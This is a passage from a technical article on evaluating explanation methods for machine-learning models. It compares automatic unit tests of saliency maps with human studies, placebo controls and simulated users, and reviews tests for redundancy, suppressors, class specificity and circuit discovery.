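| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

These are median ratings. Participants clearly rejected the networks with wrong labels, random weights or unfamiliar breeds, but mainly because the predictions were wrong, and they rarely cited the maps. For the network that relied on the background, most participants shown each method's maps said the maps did not highlight what they expected. They had noticed the problem, but some still recommended the network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a map that can reveal a fault may not change people's decisions.

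The ratings are a little more encouraging than that conclusion. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating fell by two points when the network relied on the background. Because all participants saw maps, it is hard to say how much of the fall the maps caused. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people know what dogs look like and might depend less on predicted labels in an unfamiliar field.

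In practice, the engineer with the knee X-rays may not know to look for a hospital tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), who devised that example, tested how much such knowledge matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images, then measured how often adding the same cue to other images switched the network's answer to that class. They counted a network as faulty if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

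The human study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. One group learned about possible spurious cues in advance and the other did not. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers with SmoothGrad, with TCAV, with a list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction, or with the predictions alone. The median ratings, on the same five-point scale, were as follows:

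| Explanation | Not told, sound | Not told, faulty | Told, sound | Told, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject the faulty network conclusively, and that among informed participants only those shown TCAV rejected it. But the informed TCAV group was also less willing to recommend the sound network. The faulty network's median score was one point lower than the sound network's with both SmoothGrad and TCAV, whether or not participants knew about the cues, so neither method had an advantage in the difference between medians. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and if each of the 200 people took part in only one of the eight combinations of explanation and instruction, there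 would be only about 25 people in each. The study gives good reason to doubt that maps alone expose an unknown cue, but it is weaker evidence that TCAV is better than SmoothGrad.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may be effective for detecting cues the user doesn't know about. It proposes an automatic measure that applies to every type of explanation. Both positions may be right, because explanations of sound and faulty networks can differ in measurable ways that an untrained person wouldn't notice.

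A study can also make the user's job too easy by choosing the images for her. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) objects to experiments that show participants only images containing the fault, because they assume somebody has already found those images. If the hospital tag appears on 1% of the X-rays and the engineer looks at 20 maps chosen at random, she has only an 18% chance of seeing the tag, even if the method is perfectly faithful.

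### The placebo explanation

Human studies need controls as much as unit tests do. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave some participants random importance scores, which they call a "placebo explanation". The 796 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, saw explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and chose which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were from New York, so the New York model was the right answer.

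Each participant made ten comparisons with one type of explanation. Two of the types, ridge and lasso, are linear models whose coefficients serve as their own explanation. The "dense" data had 19 numerical features, and the "sparse" data had eight more, mostly yes/no categories. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
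| Ridge coefficients | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

People shown random scores should not have been able to reach 60.2% if they learned only from the explanation. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions told them not to. Choosing that way gives the right answer in five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, close to the observed 49.5% and 60.2%. On sparse data, SHAP's result was 19.5 points better than guessing but only 9.3 points better than the random-score placebo, so without the placebo group the researchers would have credited SHAP with about twice the benefit.

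Ridge coefficients did worse than random scores on sparse data, even though they come directly from the model. This supports the view that an accurate explanation can still be unhelpful. The ridge and SHAP explanations described different models, so their results aren't directly comparable. The task may also have been a poor match for any feature attribution, because someone who knows which features a model uses can't directly infer how accurate it will be in New York. Dinu and colleagues also used only ten listings, and found that the choice of listing affected the answers more than most of the factors they had set out to study.

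A design from 2026 uses each question as its own control. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) evaluates explanations of question-answering models by how well a predictor $P$ can guess the model's answer to a changed question. In the first phase the predictor sees the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the changed input $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$. In the second it also gets the explanation $e$:

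$$\hat y^{(1)}=P(x,y,x_{\mathrm{cf}}),\qquad \hat y^{(2)}=P(x,y,e,x_{\mathrm{cf}}).$$

If the predictor is right 60% of the time in the first phase and 70% in the second, the explanation gets a score of 10 percentage points. Subtracting the first-phase accuracy avoids crediting the explanation for questions that are easy without it. The placebo experiment suggests also repeating the second phase with an irrelevant explanation of similar length. If that raised accuracy to 68%, very little of the improvement would have come from the original explanation's content.

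### What each kind of evidence can cover

Automatic tests can cover far more methods than human studies can. In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues scored 15 saliency methods automatically but tested only three of them with people. In their 2022 paper, they scored four methods automatically and tested one with people. The placebo experiment needed almost 800 participants to compare four kinds of explanation on a single task.

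| | Unit tests | Human studies |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the map agree with the model? | Can people read it, and do they decide better? |
| Cost | Mostly computing time, once the case exists | Recruitment, payment and ethical approval |
| Range | Many methods and settings | Usually a few popular methods |
| Control | High, especially with hand-built models | Lower, because people bring habits and prior knowledge |
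| Realism | Often low | High only with real users and real tasks |
| Common way to mislead | A pass on a property the user doesn't need | Success or failure for reasons unrelated to the map |

Human studies are less realistic than they seem. Most of these experiments asked members of the public to judge dog breeds or holiday rentals, so they were human-grounded, and a radiologist might behave quite differently. A unit test on the radiologist's own network could be closer to her problem than a study of people judging dog breeds.

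There is a strong case for treating human studies as the standard that matters when a map is meant to help someone do something. Nofshin and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely too much on an AI system and perform worse. Comparing a map with a ground truth could not have revealed this, because the harm came from how people reacted. But a human study can't replace a test of faithfulness, because false highlights can improve decisions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example.

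### Simulated users

When planning a human study, researchers can use a program in place of the participants. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) call this a SimEval in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. The researchers write down the question that users will have to answer and a rule for finding the correct answer. They then generate many examples, each containing exactly the information that a participant would see. They train a machine-learning model, called the agent, to answer the question on some of the examples and measure its accuracy on the rest. They train a separate agent for each type of explanation, so differences in accuracy show which explanations contain useful information.

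Chen and colleagues trained an agent to predict, among other things, whether a model's output would increase if a particular feature increased. The agent received the input, the model's prediction and the scores from one explanation method. Each example used a different model, so the agent couldn't memorise how one model behaved. With LIME it reached 92.9% accuracy after four training examples, presumably because the sign of a LIME coefficient nearly gives the answer. With SHAP it reached 56.3%, and with no explanation 52.1%. The researchers then recruited 80 people, 20 for each type of explanation. Each participant practised on 15 examples with feedback and answered 15 more without it.

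They ran a similar study on a fault in the training data. The fault replaced the ages of 10% of high-income people with the average, 38, and the user had to say whether a model had learned from the damaged data. For forward simulation, they used results from an earlier human study by Hase and Bansal. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to accuracy, compared with seeing no explanation. The figures for the agents come from the largest amount of data in each experiment.

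| Task | Explanation | Gain for the agent | Gain for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Predict the output | Anchors | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 39.4 | 20.8 |
| Effect of raising a feature | SHAP | 4.6 | −7.2 |
| Effect of raising a feature | GAM | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| Find the data fault | SHAP | 32.7 | 26.7 |
| Find the data fault | GAM | 32.7 | 23.7 |
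| Find the data fault | LIME | 8.6 | 7.3 |

Anchors explains a prediction with a simple rule, and a GAM adds up separate functions of its features, so its own structure provides the explanation. The two columns correlate at about 0.91. Where the agent gained at least 20 points, people did too. Chen and colleagues warn that smaller differences are less reliable. On the question about raising a feature, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did worse. The human figures are also uncertain. For predicting the output, the reported margins are 8.8 points with LIME and 6.9 without an explanation, so the near-perfect match in the first row is partly luck.

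People's absolute accuracy was much lower than the agent's. With 1,000 training examples and LIME, the agent correctly answered 99.7% of the questions about raising a feature, while people correctly answered 69.4%. Many participants learned to use the scores, but others did not. An agent can also find information that no person would. For example, if a method added 0.001 to every score whenever the answer was "yes", an agent could learn to answer perfectly, but a person looking at a bar chart would not notice the difference. High agent accuracy therefore shows that the information is present, and when agent accuracy is low, people will probably not find the information either.

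Nofshin and colleagues wanted to use simulated users to find out why one method beats another. Comparisons of named methods often disagree. Chen and colleagues found LIME best for counterfactual questions, but Hase and Bansal had found a different method best. Nofshin and colleagues therefore generate explanations that satisfy a chosen property, such as faithfulness, robustness or low complexity, and give them to a simulated user built on explicit assumptions about memory and learning. They can also limit how much information this user handles, and they call this limit a cognitive budget.

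The simulations predicted that faithfulness would help people predict a model's output and detect whether it had used a forbidden feature, such as gender in a loan decision. Robustness would matter more for "what if" questions, and the value of a short explanation would depend on the user's cognitive budget. Nofshin and colleagues report that experiments with real users confirmed all of these predictions. Some of the predictions were fairly safe, since it would be surprising if an unfaithful explanation helped anyone detect a forbidden feature, but the result for robustness was less obvious. The simulated users were best at predicting the decisions of the top-performing participants, so the simulations may overestimate how well other people would do.

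### Whether automatic scores predict human performance

Both sets of simulations are evidence that an automatic result can predict what people will do, at least when it concerns the same question people have to answer. Theory also gives some support. People given SHAP scores correctly answered only 41.4% (± 6.1 points) of the questions about raising a feature, so they may have done worse than guessing. The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues concern this kind of question, and a participant who thought a positive score meant that raising the feature would raise the output could easily have gone wrong.

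The evidence for general faithfulness scores is thinner and less favourable. The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues allows a rough comparison. They placed birds on sky and dogs on bamboo, and trained a network that was 97% accurate when shown only the backgrounds. They then scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the background. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, SmoothGrad 0.63 and the gradient 0.62. In the human study, the median rating of the background-dependent network was lower than that of the sound network with SmoothGrad and the gradient, but not with integrated gradients. The method with the best automatic score was therefore the least helpful to people. But the participants judged different networks, which classified dog breeds, and 54 people are too few to rank three methods reliably.

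The score also depends on the choice of ideal map. A second version weighted the background by the map that the same method produced for the background without an animal. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 on that version and 0.075 on the first. The second version mostly measures whether a method's map of the background stays similar when an animal is added. An edge detector would do well on it, so there is little reason to expect this score to predict human performance.

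The 2022 study suggests the opposite. On the dog-breed task with a planted tag, SmoothGrad's maps had a similarity to an ideal map of the tag of 0.76 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 for networks that ignored it. Part of both figures may come from dark areas that the maps share, but a difference of 0.03 gives a viewer very little help in telling the networks apart. It is therefore unsurprising that participants with SmoothGrad never firmly rejected the faulty network. Here the contrast between the two networks would have predicted the human result better than the faulty network's high score alone.

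### Running the two in sequence

A team can compromise by using small tests to choose which methods to include in a human study. Suppose it has 20 candidate methods, four of which would help its engineers, and wants 20 participants per method, as in the studies by Chen and colleagues. With one control group, testing every method would take 420 people. If the small tests pass 90% of the useful methods and 30% of the useless ones, an average of 3.6 useful and 4.8 useless methods remain. Testing those methods, with the control group, would take about 188 people.

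The team could also keep all 420 participants and put about 45 in each group, which would reduce the margin of error from 12.4 points to 8.3. However, there is a 34% chance that the first stage would reject at least one of the four useful methods. The benefit depends on how much more often the first stage passes useful methods than useless ones. If it passed half of each, choosing methods at random would work just as well.

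For the hospital tag, the first stage could use the same X-rays with two networks, one that relies on the tag and one that doesn't. A method would pass if the tag's share of the map is clearly larger for the first network. A simulated user could then try to tell the networks apart using a realistic number of maps. In the second stage, engineers would judge sound and faulty networks without knowing which cue to look for. Some would see the method's maps, some would see maps from unrelated images as a placebo, and some would see only predictions.

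A useful score for the second stage is the percentage of faulty networks that people reject minus the percentage of sound networks they reject. If engineers with maps reject 70% of the faulty networks and 40% of the sound ones, and engineers without maps reject 50% and 20%, both groups score 30 points. The maps have made the engineers more suspicious but no better at telling faulty networks from sound ones. A researcher who tested only faulty networks would see the rejection rate rise from 50% to 70% and conclude that the maps had helped.

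The first stage can discard a useful method if it tests the wrong property. Suppose it tests whether the scores show the effect of raising a feature, a test that LIME passes and SHAP fails. If the engineers need to find the damaged ages in the training data, the team has kept a method with which people were right 48.0% of the time and discarded one with which they were right 67.4% of the time. Testing one map at a time can cause the same mistake. With SHAP scores, the agent detected the damaged ages with 63.2% accuracy from a single example and 99.8% from 100 examples, because an odd cluster of scores at age 38 is easy to see on a chart of many people but can't be seen from one person's scores.

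Guided backpropagation shows how a useless method might pass. The 2022 paper tested it on hand X-rays, using a network that estimated the patient's age group and a hospital tag as the planted cue. The method's maps had a similarity of 0.81 to the ideal map, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for the other three methods, so a first stage that used only networks relying on the tag would have ranked it first. But for a network that ignored the tag, its maps also had the highest similarity of the four, at 0.61, so an engineer using it would probably raise many false alarms. Including the second network in the first stage reduces this risk, but it can't exclude methods like those in the 2020 study, whose maps people understood but did not act on.

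When a method passes the first stage but people do no better with it, the simulated user can help find the reason. If the agent also failed, the maps probably don't contain the answer to the users' question, and the team needs another method. If the agent succeeded, the maps do contain the answer, and the team should try a different display or more practice before giving up on the method. Chen and colleagues used agents in a similar way before their study of damaged data. The agents needed many examples to find the fault, so the researchers showed participants 1,000 explanations at once as scatter plots.

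## Other properties that small tests could target

A first round of small tests can keep the wrong methods if it checks a property that users don't need. Published lists of explanation properties offer alternatives. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects twelve properties, the "Co-12" (every name begins with "co"), from the theoretical literature and reviews how 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 measured them. A third of the reviewed papers that introduced a new method supported it only with examples.

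### Which properties a small test can settle

The last column of this table is a judgement about how much a test without people can establish.

| Property | Meaning | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | A small test |
| Contrastivity | Explanations of different outputs differ | A small test, if the outputs use different features |
| Confidence | Any stated uncertainty is accurate | A small test, for sampling error |
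| Correctness | The explanation agrees with the model | A small test on a hand-built model, an approximation on a trained one |
| Completeness | The explanation covers the model's behaviour | An approximation |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | An approximation |
| Compactness | The explanation is short | Counting gives the size, but people decide what is short enough |
| Covariate complexity | The features make sense to a person | People |
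| Composition | The presentation is clear | People |
| Context | The explanation suits the user's needs | People, or a rough simulation of them |
| Coherence | The explanation fits prior knowledge | People, at least to supply the expectations |
| Controllability | The user can influence the explanation | People |

About 60 of the reviewed papers measured coherence by comparing explanations with what experts would expect. Only two checked whether networks that compute the same function get the same explanation, although that check has a much clearer answer.

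The names of properties can also mislead. *EXCODER* (2026), which explains time series classifiers, measures coherence by whether different explanation methods agree. Methods that share a weakness could agree on maps that would surprise an expert.

Subhash and colleagues reduce the twelve properties to four: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. Homogeneity, which is missing from the Co-12 list, requires explanations to be equally good for different groups, such as men and women. If a method puts 80% of its score on a hospital tag in men's X-rays and 50% in women's, engineers will probably miss the tag more often in women's. But the network might rely on the tag less for women, so the tester needs a hand-built model that treats both groups alike. A method that gives everyone useless maps would pass, so the test should also set a minimum quality for each group.

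### Credit for redundant features

Suppose an alarm has two sensors, $a$ and $b$, and outputs the higher reading:

$$f(a,b) = \max(a,b).$$

At $(1,1)$ the output is 1. Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves it at 1, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives scores of $(0,0)$. Shapley values with a baseline of zero are $(0.5, 0.5)$, because whichever sensor is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing.

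Integrated gradients has no unique answer here because the path from the baseline runs along $a=b$, where the function has a kink and no gradient. Software will still return a number, but it depends on how the function is coded. If the slope of a ReLU at zero is taken to be zero, $a$ gets the whole score when the code computes $a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, and $b$ gets it when the code computes $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$.

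A tester who wants to explain the rise from 0 to 1 can require at least one of the two scores to be nonzero. Requiring equal scores is stricter and suits a user who wants to see every piece of evidence. The equal-scores requirement would be unfair to a method that looks for the smallest sufficient region, since one sensor is enough. $(0,0)$ is correct for an engineer who only wants to know what happens if one sensor fails.

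A method that highlights everything passes both conditions. To rule it out, the tester can add an unused third input, which must get zero credit, and repeat the test with the model $f(a,b)=a$, where $b$ must also get zero credit.

Khakzar and colleagues ran an image version in which either of two patches alone produced nearly the same output. They measured the correlation between the credit given to each patch across 1,000 images. The table gives the result, along with results from their tests of an almost irrelevant patch and of class specificity, the requirement that a map depend on the class it explains.

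| Method | Redundant patches (higher is better) | Irrelevant patch (lower is better) | Two patches, two classes (lower is better) | One patch, two classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| Gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 |
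| FullGrad | −0.130 | 1.00 | 0.931 | 0.951 |
| IBA | −0.223 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.571 | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.845 |
| Extremal Perturbations | −0.680 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 |

The result for Extremal Perturbations makes sense because the method searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, so it tends to choose one patch.

However, a correlation doesn't measure whether the split is equal. A method that gave the first patch nine times as much credit as the second in every image would score 1. A method that split a fixed total of 1 almost equally, as $(0.51, 0.49)$ in one image and $(0.49, 0.51)$ in the next, would score −1. The relative difference between the two patches' credit, averaged over the images, would be a better score.

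### Suppressor variables

A model can also need a feature that has no relation to the label. Suppose one microphone records speech plus the hum of a machine, and a second records only the hum. If $s$ is the speech and $d$ the hum, the inputs are

$$a = s + d, \qquad b = d,$$

and the label is $s$. Speech and hum are independent, so $b$ alone says nothing about the label. But the model $f = a - b$ is always exactly right, and it has to use $b$ to cancel the hum. Statisticians call $b$ a suppressor variable.

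If $s=2$ and $d=3$, then $a=5$ and $b=3$. With a baseline of zero, input times gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give scores of $(5,-3)$. These scores are correct if the ground truth is which features the model uses. If the ground truth is which features are related to the label in the data, $b$ should get zero, and all three methods fail.

Haufe and colleagues raised this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A linear model that decodes brain activity can give a large weight to a sensor that records only noise, because the model can use it to cancel noise in another sensor. A neuroscientist who read the weights as a map of the activity would look in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues replace the weights with a pattern computed from the covariance between each input and the output.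 If speech and hum both have a variance of 1, the pattern for $a-b$ is $(1,0)$, which gives the suppressor $b$ a value of zero.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2022), Wilming and colleagues proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that definition, most of the methods they tested could not distinguish important features from suppressors. A 2023 paper by Wilming and colleagues derived similar failures mathematically for a classification problem with two features.

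The opposing view is that a saliency map should describe the model. If the second microphone breaks, $f$ stops working, but the engineer would not learn this from a map that gave $b$ zero. The pattern can also give credit to an input that the model ignores. A model that predicts $a/2$ ignores $b$, but its output still contains hum, so it is correlated with $b$ and the pattern is $(2,1)$.

Each position is right about its own question. But highlighting a suppressor doesn't seem to make a method incorrect in general, since a method that describes the model has to highlight it. The criticism does apply to anyone who reads a highlighted feature as a sign of a relation in the data.

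Shapley values that use the statistical links between features don't resolve the question either. If speech and hum are normally distributed with zero mean and equal variance, someone who knows only that $a=5$ expects the speech to be 2.5. The scores are then $(2.25, -0.25)$. The suppressor still gets some credit, though much less, because it is informative once $a$ is known.

A suppressor test should therefore state whether its ground truth concerns the data or the model. If it concerns the data, a method that correlates each input with the label would pass without using the model at all. If it concerns the model, the tester can compare $a-b$ with $a/2$ and require the score for $b$ to be zero for $a/2$.

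### Positive and negative influence

The suppressor's negative score is correct, but a heatmap that shows only the size of each score would present it as evidence for the output. A small test of signs can use a model such as

$$f(p,n) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n)$$

at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero. The features contribute separately, so the scores should be 2 and −3. A method might get the signs right by luck or by always treating the second feature as negative. The tester can rule this out by explaining $-f$ as well, where both signs must reverse.

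Input times gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values pass the test. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals at each ReLU, so it gives $(2,0)$ for $f$ and $(0,3)$ for $-f$. It finds the supporting feature both times but never shows the opposing one. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the user needs evidence against the output.

"Positive" can also mean either that a feature raises the output relative to a baseline or that increasing the feature would raise the output. For $f(x)=2x$ at $x=-1$, the feature lowers the output by 2 relative to a baseline of zero, but the gradient is +2. The test's definition has to specify which meaning applies.

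AttributionLab's colour network is the clearest existing test of whether a method gets signs right, and DeepSHAP often gave the wrong signs on it. Fresz and colleagues test signs on trained networks, using mosaics of photographs. They define specificity as the amount of negative credit on the other classes' photographs divided by the total absolute credit on those photographs. Only four of the methods they compared produce negative scores: integrated gradients, SHAP, B-cos and LRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

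The correct answer is less certain here than for positive credit. A photograph of a sports car may be neutral for the class "tabby cat" rather than evidence against it, especially if the map explains the raw class score. In that case, a map that gave the car a single faint positive pixel and zero everywhere else would be almost exactly right, but its specificity would be 0.

### Class specificity

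A saliency map for "tabby cat" should differ from the map for "sports car" on the same image if the two classes depend on different parts of it. The simplest test uses a model with two outputs, $z_1=x_1$ and $z_2=x_2$. The map for $z_1$ must assign zero to $x_2$, and the map for $z_2$ must assign zero to $x_1$. The test should use the raw scores rather than softmax probabilities, because each probability depends on both inputs.

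Khakzar and colleagues built two versions of the test for images. Extremal Perturbations did best on the version with two patches, one for each class, scoring 0.039. Its score worsened to 0.759 on the version with only one patch, which was relevant to the first class and nearly irrelevant to the second. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that removal-based methods may converge on the only predictive feature in the image, even if it predicts another class. Grad-CAM was the only method that did well on both versions.

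Random maps can score well on the version with two patches. The score measures how much the two maps overlap, relative to how strongly each highlights its own patch. If each map highlighted a random 10% of the pixels, about 1% would appear in both, and the score would be about 0.10, which is better than Grad-CAM's 0.176 because lower scores are better. The tester should also require that each map highlight its own patch more strongly than the other patch.

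The version with one patch has the opposite weakness. Its score is the correlation, across images, between how much the patch stands out in the map for the right class and in the map for the wrong one. Suppose the patch is 10, 20 and 30 times as salient as its surroundings in the maps for the right class, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 times as salient in the maps for the wrong class. The correlation is 1, the worst possible result, even though the maps for the wrong class barely show the patch.

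The mosaics of Fresz and colleagues also test class specificity, but a trained network may use features in a photograph of something else as evidence for a cat. Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter design by Rao and colleagues, who gave each photograph in the mosaic its own output head. No visual information passes between the photographs, so any attribution outside the photograph being explained is an error.

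### Stability under harmless changes

Subhash and colleagues explain that stability matters because people often assume an explanation also applies to similar-looking inputs. But a network's behaviour can change quickly between such inputs, and a correct map must then change too. A stability test therefore needs an input change that certainly doesn't affect the network's behaviour, which is hard to find.

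One test changes an input that the model ignores. Suppose $f = x_1x_2$ and the data also contain a room number. Changing the room number from 10 to 200 does not affect $f$, so the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ should not change. Shapley values based on conditional expectations can fail this test if room numbers are correlated with the other inputs. LIME and other methods that draw random samples can give different scores on each run even when the input is the same, so the tester should first run them several times on the unchanged input to measure this variation.

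A saliency map that is the same for every input is perfectly stable. To rule it out, the tester can add an input that affects the output, such as a switch that makes the output equal $x_1$ when on and $x_2$ when off. To pass, a method must keep the credit the same when the irrelevant room number changes and shift it between $x_1$ and $x_2$ when the switch flips.

Most published checks are less exact. They change the input slightly, in a way that hardly affects the output, and measure how similar the two maps are. In the alarm with two sensors, the output is 1 at both $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$. Between these inputs, Shapley values change only from $(0.505, 0.495)$ to $(0.495, 0.505)$, but integrated gradients changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. A stability check would count the larger change against integrated gradients, even though a different sensor now sets the output.

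The input shift of Kindermans and colleagues avoids this ambiguity, because the network's response stays exactly the same.

### Location in time series

In an electrocardiogram or a recording from a machine, the user often wants to know when something happened. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, provides software for building such tests. It generates each series as

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{n} + \mathbf{f},$$

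where $\mathbf{n}$ is a background, such as random noise, and $\mathbf{f}$ is a pattern that is zero outside a known window. In one example, each series has 100 time steps and a window of 30 steps at a random position. One class has a smooth pulse in the window and the other has an oscillation. A map passes if enough of its score falls in the window, where a random map would put about 30%.

A method could pass by marking the largest input values, without using the network. If the pattern is a flat bump of height 3 on noise with a standard deviation of 1, a map that copies the size of each value puts about 62% of its score in the window. Adding a second conspicuous pattern that is equally common in both classes would expose this. The copied map would highlight the second pattern, but a faithful map of a network that ignores that pattern would not.

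Baer warns that the network may learn a shortcut, such as a difference in the overall statistics of the two classes. The example could contain one, because it normalises the data and a pulse has a different average from an oscillation. If the software normalises each series separately, a pulse of height 3 over 30 of 100 steps raises the mean by 0.9, and subtracting the mean lowers the background by 0.9. An oscillation that averages zero causes no shift. The network could then recognise the class from the background, and a map that highlighted the background would be correct.

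To check whether the background contains a clue, the tester can cut out the window and train a separate network on what remains. If that network does better than guessing, there is a clue in the background. Baer describes the software but doesn't compare saliency methods. In the experiment by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, even the best method for time series was far from the ground truth.

### Known circuits inside a network

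The same design works for methods that look for circuits, which are the internal parts of a network responsible for a task and the connections between them. Nobody knows the correct circuit for an ordinary trained network, just as nobody knows the correct saliency map.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers (the type of network used for language models) with known circuits. To make 85 of them, they first used a compiler called Tracr to turn short programs into transformers that carry out the programs exactly. Most of the weights in these transformers are zero, so a search method tuned on them might not work on ordinary networks. The researchers therefore trained new transformers to reproduce each program's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

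During training, Gupta and colleagues run the new transformer on one input but replace one component's signal with the one it produces on another input. They make the matching replacement in the compiled version and train the transformer to give the same output. An older form of this training left the unassigned components free to influence the answer, so they also replace those components' signals and penalise any change in the output. They trained the 16 main models until both conditions held for every validation example.

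Replacing the signals of components outside the circuits with averages had no effect, but setting the signals to zero did for some components. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The choice of replacement matters much as the choice of baseline does for saliency methods.

Five search methods were tested on the 16 models and scored by AUROC, the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which replaces the signals on connections and measures the effect, did best overall. It clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC was not significantly better than EAP-IG, which estimates the effects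 from gradients averaged over several steps.

Plain EAP, which uses a single gradient, did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect agreement. Ordinary training may not produce such small gradients, which weakens their argument that methods that fail on these simple models will also fail on large ones.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used one model with a known circuit alongside real language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". For the real models, they measured how much the selected circuit's behaviour differed from the whole model's, with 0 the best score.

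| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance (lower is better) | Llama-3.1 8B, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average signals as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| EAP, signals from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
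| Exact replacement, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run |

Exact replacement did worse than random on the known circuit but had the smallest distance on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest its results were uneven because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because measuring connections separately may not predict the effect of removing several together. As in the alarm example, if either of two connections is enough, cutting only one changes nothing, so both look useless.

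The columns also measure different things, because a selected circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the true connections. The comparison includes only one model with a known circuit, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the scores and how much from the models.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended InterpBench to train a network that predicts circuits in models it has not seen. Of 30 further candidates, only 8 passed their check that training had reproduced the program. Their method had a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 held-out cases, below EAP-IG, which had the highest median. But ACDC ranked first when they calculated AUROC from every possible threshold instead of ten circuit sizes.

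A method can also have a high AUROC and still give the user a poor circuit. In Tan and colleagues' cases, the median circuit contains only 5.7% of the connections. Suppose a model has 1,000 connections, 57 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks 50 wrong ones first, then all 57 right ones. Its AUROC is about 0.95, but only 7 of its top 57 are right. When Tan and colleagues limited each selected circuit to the size of the true one, their method's median precision was 0.534 and median recall was 0.462. ACDC and plain EAP did better on both measures despite slightly lower AUROCs.

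*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counted missed and false connections separately on InterpBench's 16 main cases. Missed connections made up 72% of EAP's errors, 75% of EAP-IG's and 81% of those from the paper's own method, CircuitLasso. Redundancy could be one cause, but a strict cut-off for including connections would have the same effect. Testing the methods on a small transformer with two interchangeable connections would help distinguish these explanations.

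### Choosing the next property

Nauta and colleagues recommend combining tests to cover as many properties as possible. That makes sense for a general-purpose library, whose designers can't know how people will use the maps. A team with one use in mind can start with the decision the map will inform and ask which kind of error in the map would do the most harm.

Suppose a factory wants to know whether it can remove one of its alarm's two sensors. A map of $(0.5, 0.5)$ might lead the engineers to keep both, even though either is enough when the two agree. They need a test whose known answer is the effect of removing a sensor. It should include cases where the sensors disagree, because the first sensor is essential when the readings are $(1,0)$. If the engineers instead want to know which readings set off yesterday's alarm, the redundancy test is the right one, and a map of $(0,0)$ becomes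 the harmful answer.

The same reasoning applies to other users. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses needs class specificity, because a map that highlights the same shadow for both doesn't help her choose. A scientist looking for the source of a brain signal should test for suppressors using the data as ground truth, while an engineer maintaining the decoder should use the model as ground truth.

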